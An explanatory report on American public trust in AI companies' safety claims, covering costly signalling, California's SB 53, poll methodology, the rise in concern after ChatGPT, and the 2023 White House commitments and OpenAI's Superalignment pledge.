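# Public trust in AI companies' safety claims since ChatGPT

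## Safety claims, reassurance and how trust is measured

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Public worry about artificial intelligence rose sharply over the following year, and the companies that build the most capable systems responded with pledges, published safety rules, outside testing and, in September 2026, a call to slow down. Much of this response consists of safety claims, which are public statements by a company that it is handling the risks of its AI. The commitments that 15 of these companies made to the White House in 2023 list earning public trust as a duty, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

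Whether people trust an AI company more after it announces a safety measure depends on the kind of claim the company made, since outsiders can check only some claims. It also depends on what a pollster means by trust, a word that covers several attitudes that can change independently.

### What an outsider can check

Statements of intent give outsiders the least to check. They include ethical principles, mission statements and most voluntary commitments (public promises that no law requires). Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that such principles are not binding and that people outside a company can rarely tell whether its conduct matches them. The lead author worked at OpenAI at the time, so this criticism came partly from within the industry. These weaknesses have led to accusations of "ethics washing" or, more recently, "safetywashing",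 which means presenting work or promises as safety when they do little to reduce the risk.

As a remedy, they proposed verifiable claims, which are statements that could turn out false and that evidence can support or undermine. Unlike "We take safety seriously," a promise to give a government laboratory access to every new model 30 days before release would qualify, because someone could catch the company breaking it. They compared this with flying, where passengers trust the laws, norms and institutions around an aircraft manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety.

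Procedures are more specific. The usual one is a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone can compare this year's version with last year's, but outsiders can't see whether staff followed it in the week before a launch. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a structural conflict of interest in which the company that judges whether a model is safe enough also wants to ship it, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early.

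Companies publish test results as numbers, often in a "system card" that accompanies a new model. These numbers look like hard evidence, but according to the same 2026 paper, public documents usually leave out the exact test conditions, whether the result holds outside the test, and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

An outside audit should close some of those gaps. Brundage, now at an organisation that promotes auditing, and the other authors propose four "assurance levels" for audits of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. At the lower levels auditors lean on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system. At the top level they could rule out material deception by the company. The authors placed the best existing practice at level 1 and judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so in January 2026 an "independently tested" model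 was still one whose testers had taken a good deal on trust. Companies could also influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. (Several of the co-authors belong to organisations that assess AI models, METR and Apollo Research among them, and would presumably gain from more auditing. That doesn't make the argument wrong.)

In California, a false safety claim can now bring a legal penalty. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law's text, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), limits this to risks of death or serious injury to more than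 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. An analysis for the California Legislature records two late changes, an exemption for statements made reasonably and in good faith and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worried that if companies can be penalized for a false statement about catastrophe but not for silence, cautious lawyers will advise silence.

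### Why a costly signal is easier to believe

A company knows more than the public about how careful it is, and it has a motive to look careful whether or not it is. Economists and political scientists have a standard explanation of when claims made under these conditions are credible, based on costly signals. A costly signal is an action that people believe because a company that didn't mean it would lose too much by taking it.

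Suppose being believed is worth B to any firm, in sales or goodwill. Sending the signal costs a careful firm c(careful) and a careless one c(careless). The signal separates them when

c(careful) < B < c(careless)

An observer learns something from a safety signal when only a careful firm finds it worth sending. Careful and careless firms can both issue a press release at almost no expense, so both do, and the observer learns nothing. An audit with full access requires fees and staff time from either firm, but it also exposes the careless firm's carelessness. *Costly Signaling*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, similarly argues that only states that care enough will bear the expense of imposing sanctions.

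In their paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which nobody can check safety claims. Responsible developers pay for safety work, careless ones make similar claims while spending less, and buyers cannot tell the two apart.

*Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, applies the idea to AI and distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. A government or firm can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the start, for example by building large testing facilities. It can take on instalment costs, such as the expense of continuing verification. Or it can accept reducible costs, spending up front on something that may earn the money back, such as research into more interpretable models.

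Tying hands is the least expensive of these for a company and the most common in AI, but it works only if somebody is watching, because customers, journalists and lawmakers decide how much a company suffers for breaking a pledge. By the same reasoning, a $1 million penalty is a weak deterrent for a company with billions in revenue, though the headlines that came with it might be a stronger one. Heavy spending on a safeguard is evidence that a firm is committed to safety, but the safeguard can still fail.

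### Three readings of reassurance

Reassurance is a statement or procedure that leads people to think a risk is being handled, whether or not that was its purpose. This definition leaves out motive because observers interpret the same announcement in at least three ways.

On the most charitable reading, an AI company that makes a safety claim is honestly reporting work it has done. Others see the claim as marketing, since corporate customers and nervous parents would rather buy from a firm that looks careful. A third group sees it as an attempt to head off regulation by persuading lawmakers that the industry has the risks under control.

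In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, citing the risk of misuse. *Why Imperfect Actors Still Move Technology Forward* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, places the delay on the second rung of a ladder of corporate motives, "defensive adjustment", where firms adopt limited safeguards to protect their reputation or avoid a regulatory backlash. On the rung below, firms invoke principles only when it helps them against competitors, and on the rung above, safety rules start to operate inside the organisation. The ladder is a sensible way to sort behaviour, but placing GPT-2 on it requires a judgement about what OpenAI's managers were thinking, which the outward facts do little to settle.

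More than one of these readings can be true of the same safety claim. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, finds that it gives little help, and publishes the result. The company has told the truth, but it has also given its sales staff something to show a hospital or a bank, and its lobbyists an argument that mandatory testing is unnecessary. Advocates of auditing rely on this overlap, since they expect firms to submit to audits because passing one wins contracts.

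A company can make a true safety claim out of self-interest, so researchers can learn little about its motive from whether the claim is true. They can investigate a claim's accuracy and measure how it affects the people who hear it. They mostly have to infer motive from timing, lobbying and the occasional leaked document, and that inference deserves less weight than a measured effect.

### Five attitudes that often pass for one

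News reports tend to group quite different survey answers under "trust in AI". A person may, without contradiction, worry about AI in general, be happy with the chatbot on their phone, distrust the company behind it or its chief executive, be persuaded by a particular test result, and favour strict laws.

Good surveys measure these things separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 1,099 US adults, conducted from May to July 2023, with separate questions on risk, companies, governments, AI products and regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has one item on whether AI is an opportunity or a risk and another on whether it requires regulation. Questions about a specific safety claim are rarer, but *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a set on what testing can achieve.

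| Attitude | What respondents had to judge | Asked in |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI | Whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, from 1 to 7 | *Governing Artificial Intelligence* |
| Trust in AI products | Agreement with "I trust chatbots", and the same for large language models | Bullock and colleagues |
| Trust in companies | Whether the makers of large language models put safety over profits | Bullock and colleagues |
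| Belief in a particular claim | How far testing can prevent hacking, false outputs or harmful use | *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* |
| Support for regulation | Support for government rules that slow AI development | Bullock and colleagues |

These attitudes were only loosely related in the 2023 answers. On scales from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.99 for large language models, 3.42 for companies and 3.09 for governments. Support for regulation that slows AI down averaged 4.90, so on average people wanted rules from an institution they trusted less than the companies. Trust in companies was closely related to trust in AI products (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none). People who trusted companies more tended to support a slowdown less, but this link was weaker (−0.41), with trust in companies accounting for about a sixth of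 the variation in support.

Bullock and colleagues then estimated what each attitude predicts when the others are held constant. An increase of one standard deviation (the typical spread of answers) in perceived risk went with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI down. The same increase in trust in companies went with a fall of only 0.14, and had no detectable link with support for outright bans. A single survey cannot show whether these relationships are causal. If they are, a company that wants less regulation would do better to reduce people's fear of AI than to increase their trust in the company. Bullock and colleagues suggest that people who trust the firms expect voluntary safeguards and so see less need for law. But the same results could arise if people who already dislike regulation find reasons to trust the firms.

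### Reading a poll

A poll estimates the opinion of millions of people from the answers of perhaps a thousand. The margin of error is the range around a figure that allows for chance in sampling. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a margin of about 3 percentage points either way for a sample of 1,067 people and about 8 for a subgroup of 160.

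Most pollsters also weight their data, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population. This reduces bias but widens the margin of error. Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, corrects for this by dividing the sample size by the "design effect". For example, an early 2026 survey of 1,330 people by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Its results sheet, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports a design effect of 1.68, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 792 people. Its maximum margin of error is therefore 3.5 points, rather than the 2.7 calculated from the raw count.

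Comparing two polls needs another step, since both figures carry error. Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, sets out the standard error of the difference between two independent samples:

SE(p₂ − p₁) = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes. Multiplying the result by 1.96 gives the margin of error for the change. When the two polls have equal margins, the margin for the change is about 1.41 times the margin of either poll.

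Annenberg repeated its core questions in June and July 2026 with 1,320 people, according to its *AI W38 Topline* (2026). Assume the same design effect in both rounds and a share near 65%. The margin for a change is then about 4.7 points. A rise from 65% to 69% could easily be chance, while a rise to 70% would just clear the bar. (If some panel members answered both times, the samples are not fully independent and the formula needs a further term.)

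Sampling is only one source of error, because people also refuse to take part, misunderstand questions or give answers that make them look good. In *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024), Pew Research Center cites studies that found the average total error is about twice what the reported margin implies. Pew has also found that polls of people who volunteer online can have errors twice as large, on average, as polls that recruit at random.

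Question wording may matter more than any of this. Respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and earlier questions affect their answers to later ones; *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists both among the familiar biases. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a post on the blog secondraven, compares two polls from 2025. Ipsos asked about "products and services" that use AI and found Americans almost evenly split on benefits and drawbacks. Pew asked about AI more generally and found far more concern than excitement. Neither poll is wrong, but treating them as a trend would show a change in mood that never happened. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) criticise this inconsistency in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of AI polling, along with the lack of a comprehensive, long-running tracker in the United States.

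It also helps to know who paid for a survey. A sponsor with a cause can get a result that supports it without falsifying anything, by choosing the question and which answers to release.

### What a poll after an announcement can show

Suppose a company publishes a new safety framework in May, and a poll in June finds that 40% of people trust the company. That figure alone can't show whether the framework affected trust, because nobody knows what the share would have been without it. A matching poll from April would help, but any change between the two polls could also reflect other events in May or sampling error.

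A rise in trust after an announcement does not show that the announcement caused it. Similarly, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and the first White House commitments came in July 2023, but this timing does not show that the commitments frightened people.

A poll's publication date can be misleading. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey on AI, came out in June 2026, but the interviews took place from 17 to 23 February, so it does not show how people reacted to that spring's news. Polls taken in the days after a big event may catch a shift that fades within weeks, and many respondents will never have heard of the event.

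A survey experiment avoids most of these problems. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups, shows one the announcement and the other a neutral text, and asks both the same questions. Because the groups differ only by chance before reading, any difference in their answers beyond sampling error is the effect of the text. The formula for the margin of error on the difference between two polls also applies to the two groups. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, that margin is about 4.4 points, so even a fairly large experiment can miss a small effect.

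Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans that presented the environmental effects of AI as either good or bad. The positive message made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. However, the experiment concerned energy and climate rather than a company's account of its own safety work, which readers have more reason to distrust. Political scientists have run related experiments on whether voluntary action by firms weakens support for regulation.

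Experiments give clear results, but under somewhat artificial conditions. Participants read the message because the researcher shows it to them, usually without a critic's response, and give their opinion minutes later. Outside the survey, most people would scroll past it. The results are therefore better evidence of how an announcement can affect an attentive reader than of how it affected national opinion.

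### The baseline before ChatGPT

The most useful American starting point is Zhang and Dafoe's (2020) *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted by the polling firm YouGov from 6 to 14 June 2018. YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its online panel, then used matching to select 2,000 who resembled the adult population in age, gender, race and education. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded the work, and the researchers preregistered nearly all of their analysis.

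Each respondent saw five institutions, randomly chosen from 15, and rated their confidence in each to manage AI in the public's best interests. For tech companies, 41% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence, compared with 26% for the federal government. Confidence in companies to develop AI, measured by a separate question, was 44%, behind university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%).

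Because of the random draw, only 758 people rated tech companies as managers of AI. Their average score was 1.33 on a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal), with a margin of error of 0.07, according to tables published by GovAI, the authors' research centre. Named firms scored lower, with Microsoft and Amazon at 1.24, Google and Apple at 1.20, and Facebook at 0.91. The margin of error for a difference between two such scores is roughly 0.10, so the gap of 0.13 between tech companies in general and Google and Apple is probably real, while the gap of 0.09 with Microsoft and Amazon could be chance. Facebook's gap of 0.42 is well outside the margin. The survey came weeks after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data leak, although an earlier pilot had already found low confidence in the company.

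The survey also gave OpenAI as an example of a non-profit research organisation, with a note that it sought to develop safe AI. Such organisations scored 1.44 for developing AI, the same as tech companies. So even before OpenAI had a famous product or a commercial arm, its non-profit label and stated concern for safety gave it no visible advantage.

Zhang and Dafoe also found no link between trust in the institutions and support for developing AI, although earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology would suggest one. This contrasts somewhat with the 2023 survey, in which trust in companies predicted less support for slowing AI down. The surveys asked about different things five years apart, and AI had become a much less abstract subject in between.

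Dreksler and colleagues report that in July 2023, 82% of US voters agreed that tech executives cannot be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves. Trust may well have collapsed since the 2018 survey, but this result cannot be compared directly with the 41% found then, because the questions were different. The 2018 survey asked people to rate their confidence in companies on a scale, while the 2023 survey asked voters whether they agreed with a negative statement about executives. Someone with a fair amount of confidence in Microsoft could have agreed with that statement without having changed their mind.

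## How concern about AI rose after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December 2022, a month after its release, according to the technology think tank ITIF (2023). The bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Reuters). TikTok took about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram took two and a half years.

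People worried early on about cheating and false information. When Monmouth University (2023) polled 805 American adults by telephone in late January, 60% had heard of products like ChatGPT, and 65% thought it very likely students would use them to cheat on schoolwork. 78% said news articles written by AI would be a bad thing.

### The warnings of spring 2023

Larger fears about AI reached the headlines in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They raised fears that AI would spread propaganda, take even fulfilling jobs and cause humanity to lose control of its civilisation, and they objected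 to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". They also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review might at some point become important before training future systems, and replied that this point had come.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the Future of Life Institute's open letter on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the institute had collected 27,565 signatures. Roose (2023) noted in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that few came from the leading AI companies.

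News broke on 1 May that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, had left Google. Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* that Hinton regretted his life's work because it can be hard to stop bad actors from misusing it. According to the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times, Hinton denied in a tweet that he had left in protest against the company and said he had left so that he could speak freely about the risks.

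The heads of the leading companies added warnings the same month. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met President Biden to discuss regulation, and Altman then told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". On 30 May all three signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and executives from Microsoft and Google among the other signatories, and says Meta's leaders had not signed.

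More than 350 people signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the center, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that the statement was short so that people who disagreed about particular risks or remedies could all sign. Signing committed nobody to act differently, so the statement was a warning about AI rather than a safety claim. Sceptics thought the technology was too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased and incorrect answers.

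### The jump in Pew's figures

Pew Research Center began asking Americans how they felt about AI a year before ChatGPT was released. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The answers below come from Pew's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023). The 2021 version asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" but was otherwise almost the same.

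| | 1–7 Nov 2021 | 12–18 Dec 2022 | 31 July–6 Aug 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| Number of respondents | 10,260 | 11,004 | 11,201 |
| Pew's margin of error (points) | ±1.6 | ±1.4 | ±1.4 |

The standard-error formula for the difference between two polls shows how unlikely it is that chance produced the rise from 38% to 52%:

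SE = √(0.38 × 0.62/11,004 + 0.52 × 0.48/11,201) ≈ 0.0066

The standard error of the change is 0.66 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The change was 14 points, or 21 standard errors. This calculation slightly understates the margin because it ignores weighting. Pew's published margins allow for weighting, and combining them (√(1.4² + 1.4²)) gives a margin of 2.0 points, one-seventh of the rise. The one-point change between 2021 and 2022 is well within its margin of 2.1 points.

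The two samples also overlapped heavily. Pew invited every active member of the same standing panel both times, and according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2023), only 571 of the 12,932 people it invited in 2023 had joined that year. Given the response rates, at least 9,000 people must have answered in both waves. Since a person's two answers tend to be similar, the true margin of error for the change is probably narrower than calculated above. Most of the rise must also come from people who changed their answer, because the overlap makes it hard to argue that Pew reached a more worried group in 2023.

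On balance, the newly concerned came from those who had felt equally concerned and excited about AI. That group's share fell by 10 points between 2022 and 2023, while the share who were mainly excited fell by 5. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and by 16 among those over 65. It also shows that the national share who were mainly concerned stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 until June 2026.

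Pew's December 2022 poll is a slightly awkward baseline because the interviews began 12 days after ChatGPT's release. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, reported little change in attitudes since the year before. The release therefore had no visible immediate effect, though many respondents may not yet have heard of it. Pew's figure had also barely moved despite the worldwide discussion that began in June 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

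### Did other surveys show the same rise?

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) compares responses to the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey from before and after ChatGPT's release. The survey questioned 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and a different group of 1,169 in April and May 2023. The share who agreed that AI may be harmful to them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%. The share who agreed that it may be harmful to people in the USA rose from 64.5% to 70.4%, and the share who said the same of future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%.

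These increases are smaller than Pew's, and the samples are about a tenth of the size, but the increases still look real. The smallest is 5.5 points, and the formula gives a margin of error of roughly 4 points for each change, before any allowance for weighting. Anthis and colleagues also found all three increases statistically significant when they tested average answers instead of shares.

In a third series of polls, 48% of 2,200 adults in September 2021 thought the positives of wider AI use in everyday life outweighed the negatives (Morning Consult, *A Perspective of Americans’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). By 2023 the share had dropped to 38% (Stevens Institute of Technology, *TechPulse Report*, 2023). People reported knowing no more about AI than they had two years earlier.

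Monmouth's results are more mixed. It asked some of the same questions in April 2015 and January 2023, and most of the answers hardly changed. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, close to the 39% that another pollster, Cambridge Reports, found in 1987. But between the two Monmouth polls, the share worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who were "very worried" rose from 16% to 25%.

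Monmouth's 2023 poll has a wide margin of error of 5.7 points. If weighting affected the 2015 poll to the same extent, the margin for the change is between 7 and 8 points, so the 11-point rise in existential worry is probably real. The polls could easily have missed a 5-point shift in the other answers. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) also suggests that Monmouth drew unusually negative answers because it described AI as "computers being able to think for themselves". That is a fair criticism of the levels, but it matters less for the trend, because Monmouth treats the wording as unchanged in its trend tables.

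Most of the shift in general attitudes plausibly came after January 2023. Attitudes looked flat in Pew's December poll and Monmouth's January poll, and had clearly worsened by the summer. But this inference relies on comparing different questions, and Monmouth's baseline is almost eight years old, so attitudes could have improved after 2015 and then fallen back.

### Which fears rose

The evidence of an increase is strongest for broad fears of harm and for fear of extinction. These surveys have 2023 figures for privacy and misinformation, two of the concerns people mention most, but no earlier figures for comparison.

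| Belief | Before ChatGPT | 2023 | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44% (2015) | 55% (January) | Monmouth |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% (2015) | 73% (January) | Monmouth |
| AI may be harmful to me personally | 50.7% (2021) | 58.7% (April–May) | AIMS |
| AI may be harmful to future generations | 69.2% (2021) | 74.7% (April–May) | AIMS |
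| AI does more to hurt than help privacy | No reading | 53% (July–August) | Pew |
| AI does more to hurt than help people find accurate information | No reading | 27% (July–August) | Pew |

Fear for jobs was already very high in 2015, so it had less room to grow. In Pew's 2021 survey, people gave job losses as one of their main reasons for concern, alongside surveillance, hacking and the loss of human connection, according to NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022). Some people were already thinking about loss of control. A woman in her 60s, quoted in Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, feared that "robots can end up making decisions that we have no control over".

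Privacy was the clearest specific complaint about AI in summer 2023, when 53% of Americans told Pew that AI did more to hurt than help people keep their information private, and 10% said the opposite. Opinion leaned slightly positive on finding accurate information, with 33% saying AI did more to help than hurt and 40% unsure. More people saw help than harm in five of the eight uses Pew asked about, including medical care and car safety. So many Americans worried about AI in general while approving of what they thought it did in specific areas.

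The extinction figures are also hard to interpret. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", while 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. The shares total more than 100%, so at least 5% of respondents agreed with both statements. Some of them may think, for example, that control is possible but unlikely to happen. Others were probably inclined to agree with whatever they read, a common problem with agree-or-disagree questions. Monmouth's worry question avoids this problem by offering a range of answers from "very worried" to "not at all worried", and is probably the better guide.

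### Did ChatGPT cause the rise?

ChatGPT could have caused the rise in concern in two ways. People may have become worried after using the chatbot or seeing what it could do, or its success may have prompted the news coverage, the open letter and the company heads' warnings that frightened them. The timing fits both explanations, since Pew's figure was flat for the year before the release and jumped in the eight months after it.

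Personal use of ChatGPT probably explains little of the rise in concern. In July 2023, Pew Research Center (2023) found that only 24% of people who had heard of ChatGPT had ever used it, so the share among all adults was lower. For use alone to produce a 14-point rise, more than half of all users would have had to become concerned within a few months, and none could have stopped being concerned.

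People could still have formed an impression of ChatGPT without using it. AIMS offers a little support for this, as the average rating of the extent to which AIs think analytically rose from 62.7 in 2021 to 67.1 in 2023, on a scale from 0 to 100. People may find AI more threatening when it seems cleverer, but the survey does not show that those who changed their view of AI's abilities were the ones who became worried.

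Greater awareness of AI does not by itself explain the rise in concern. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33% between December 2022 and August 2023. But Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* shows that concern also rose within each group, from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. Because people who had heard a lot were less concerned in December, overall concern would have fallen slightly if others had simply joined that group and adopted its attitudes. Either what people heard about AI or how they reacted to it must have changed.

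News coverage is an obvious possible cause of the rise, but these polls are poorly suited to testing it. Pew asked how much people had heard about AI, but not what they had heard or from whom. Concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and 19 among those who had heard a little, whereas one might expect the largest rise among those who followed the subject most closely if alarming coverage was the main cause. Monmouth likewise found similar levels of existential worry among people who had followed AI news closely and those who had not. This counts somewhat against a simple media explanation, but someone could be frightened by a single headline and still reasonably report having heard "a little".

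The warnings from experts and companies came too late to explain all of the public's worry about extinction. Monmouth found 55% worried in January, two months before the open letter. The press release for the extinction statement cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future, and AIMS had done most of its spring interviews by the time the company heads signed the statement.

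The warnings may still have increased public concern. The AIMS supplement repeated a question from an earlier YouGov poll about whether AI might end the human race, and 51.5% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 46% in the YouGov poll. The AIMS interviews ran from May to July, so many of them probably took place after the statement. However, the two polls used different samples, and Anthis and colleagues could not test whether the difference was statistically significant, so it is weak evidence at most.

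The spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement all fell between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, so the surveys can't separate their effects. Weekly interviews might have shown whether concern jumped in early June, after the company heads' warning, or climbed steadily from January. A survey experiment on the extinction statement would have measured its effect on readers directly. Without either, the most defensible view is that ChatGPT set off these events but few people became worried through using it. Any estimate of how much ChatGPT's reputation, journalists or the warnings each contributed to the rise would be a guess.

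People in other countries could use much the same chatbot and read the same warnings, but *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower than in the United States in many of the 24 other countries that Pew has surveyed. This suggests that ChatGPT's release did not by itself produce American levels of concern. However, the comparison only covers levels of concern well after the release, and concern in those countries may have risen just as steeply from a lower starting point in 2021.

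The repeated questions were also all about AI, not the companies that make it. A chief executive who says his own technology might cause extinction could lose people's trust by admitting the danger, or gain it by seeming candid. Bullock and colleagues measured trust in companies in the summer the statement appeared, but there is no earlier figure to compare theirs with, so it is not possible to tell from their result whether trust fell or rose.

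## The first safety promises and their reception, 2023 to 2024

Five weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, OpenAI made the first of a series of promises about how the industry would handle the danger. Over the following ten months, companies made eight commitments to the White House, formed a joint industry body, published three safety frameworks and signed an international agreement in Seoul. All of these promises were voluntary, and none of the texts includes a penalty for breaking them.

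### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it didn't know how to do this. It thought such systems might arrive within the decade and gave itself four years to find a solution. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run their models, and chips assigned to safety research can't also train the next product. Such a promise should therefore convince people more than a statement of principles, according to the theory of costly signals, provided the company delivers the compute.

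The wording of OpenAI's pledge was ambiguous. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one source said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI had also tied the amount to the computing power it held in July 2023, so if its total capacity later quadrupled, the pledged share would be only 5% of the new total. Outsiders didn't know how much computing power the company had, so they could check the pledge only if someone inside talked.

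Six people told Kahn that the team never got anything close to 20%, and that senior managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing shares in the company, and they disagreed about whether the trouble began before or after the boardroom crisis of November 2023. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said much the same under his own name when he resigned on 17 May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work.

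OpenAI broke the best-known numerical promise of 2023 in less than a year. A senior researcher left as a result, and the company received very negative press coverage.

### Eight commitments to the White House

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. Four further commitments, grouped under the heading of trust, were to label AI-made sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research harms such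 as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Winning public trust was an explicit aim. The text says companies have a duty to "earn the people's trust" and calls red-teaming essential for "ensuring public confidence in AI".

The commitments covered less than the headlines suggested. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to future ones "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded GPT-4 and the other systems people were already using. The labelling promise left out written text, so it did not cover chatbot-written essays that students handed in.

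Companies would red-team each major new model and publish a report on it, but none of the eight commitments states which findings should stop a release. The preamble says companies must make sure products are safe before introducing them, but a company could find a serious weakness, report it, release the model anyway and still claim to have kept the specific promises. The text also does not assign anyone to check that companies comply. They would draw on independent experts for red-teaming, but choose those experts themselves.

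Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed up on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out that the White House changed the scope for this group to models more powerful than each company's own best. Under the July version, a firm that never caught up with GPT-4 could have signed without ever having to do anything about a particular model.

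The administration presented the commitments as temporary. They would last until regulation covered the same ground, and their text describes them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also called them a valuable first step that must lead to binding rules (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

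One commitment was to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one. Their joint announcement on OpenAI's website, *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), said the Forum would promote safety research, identify good practice, build a public library of tests and share information with governments. Members had to show a "strong commitment to frontier model safety", but the announcement doesn't say who would judge this or what would happen to a member that fell short. It also doesn't set a level of danger at which members would have to act.

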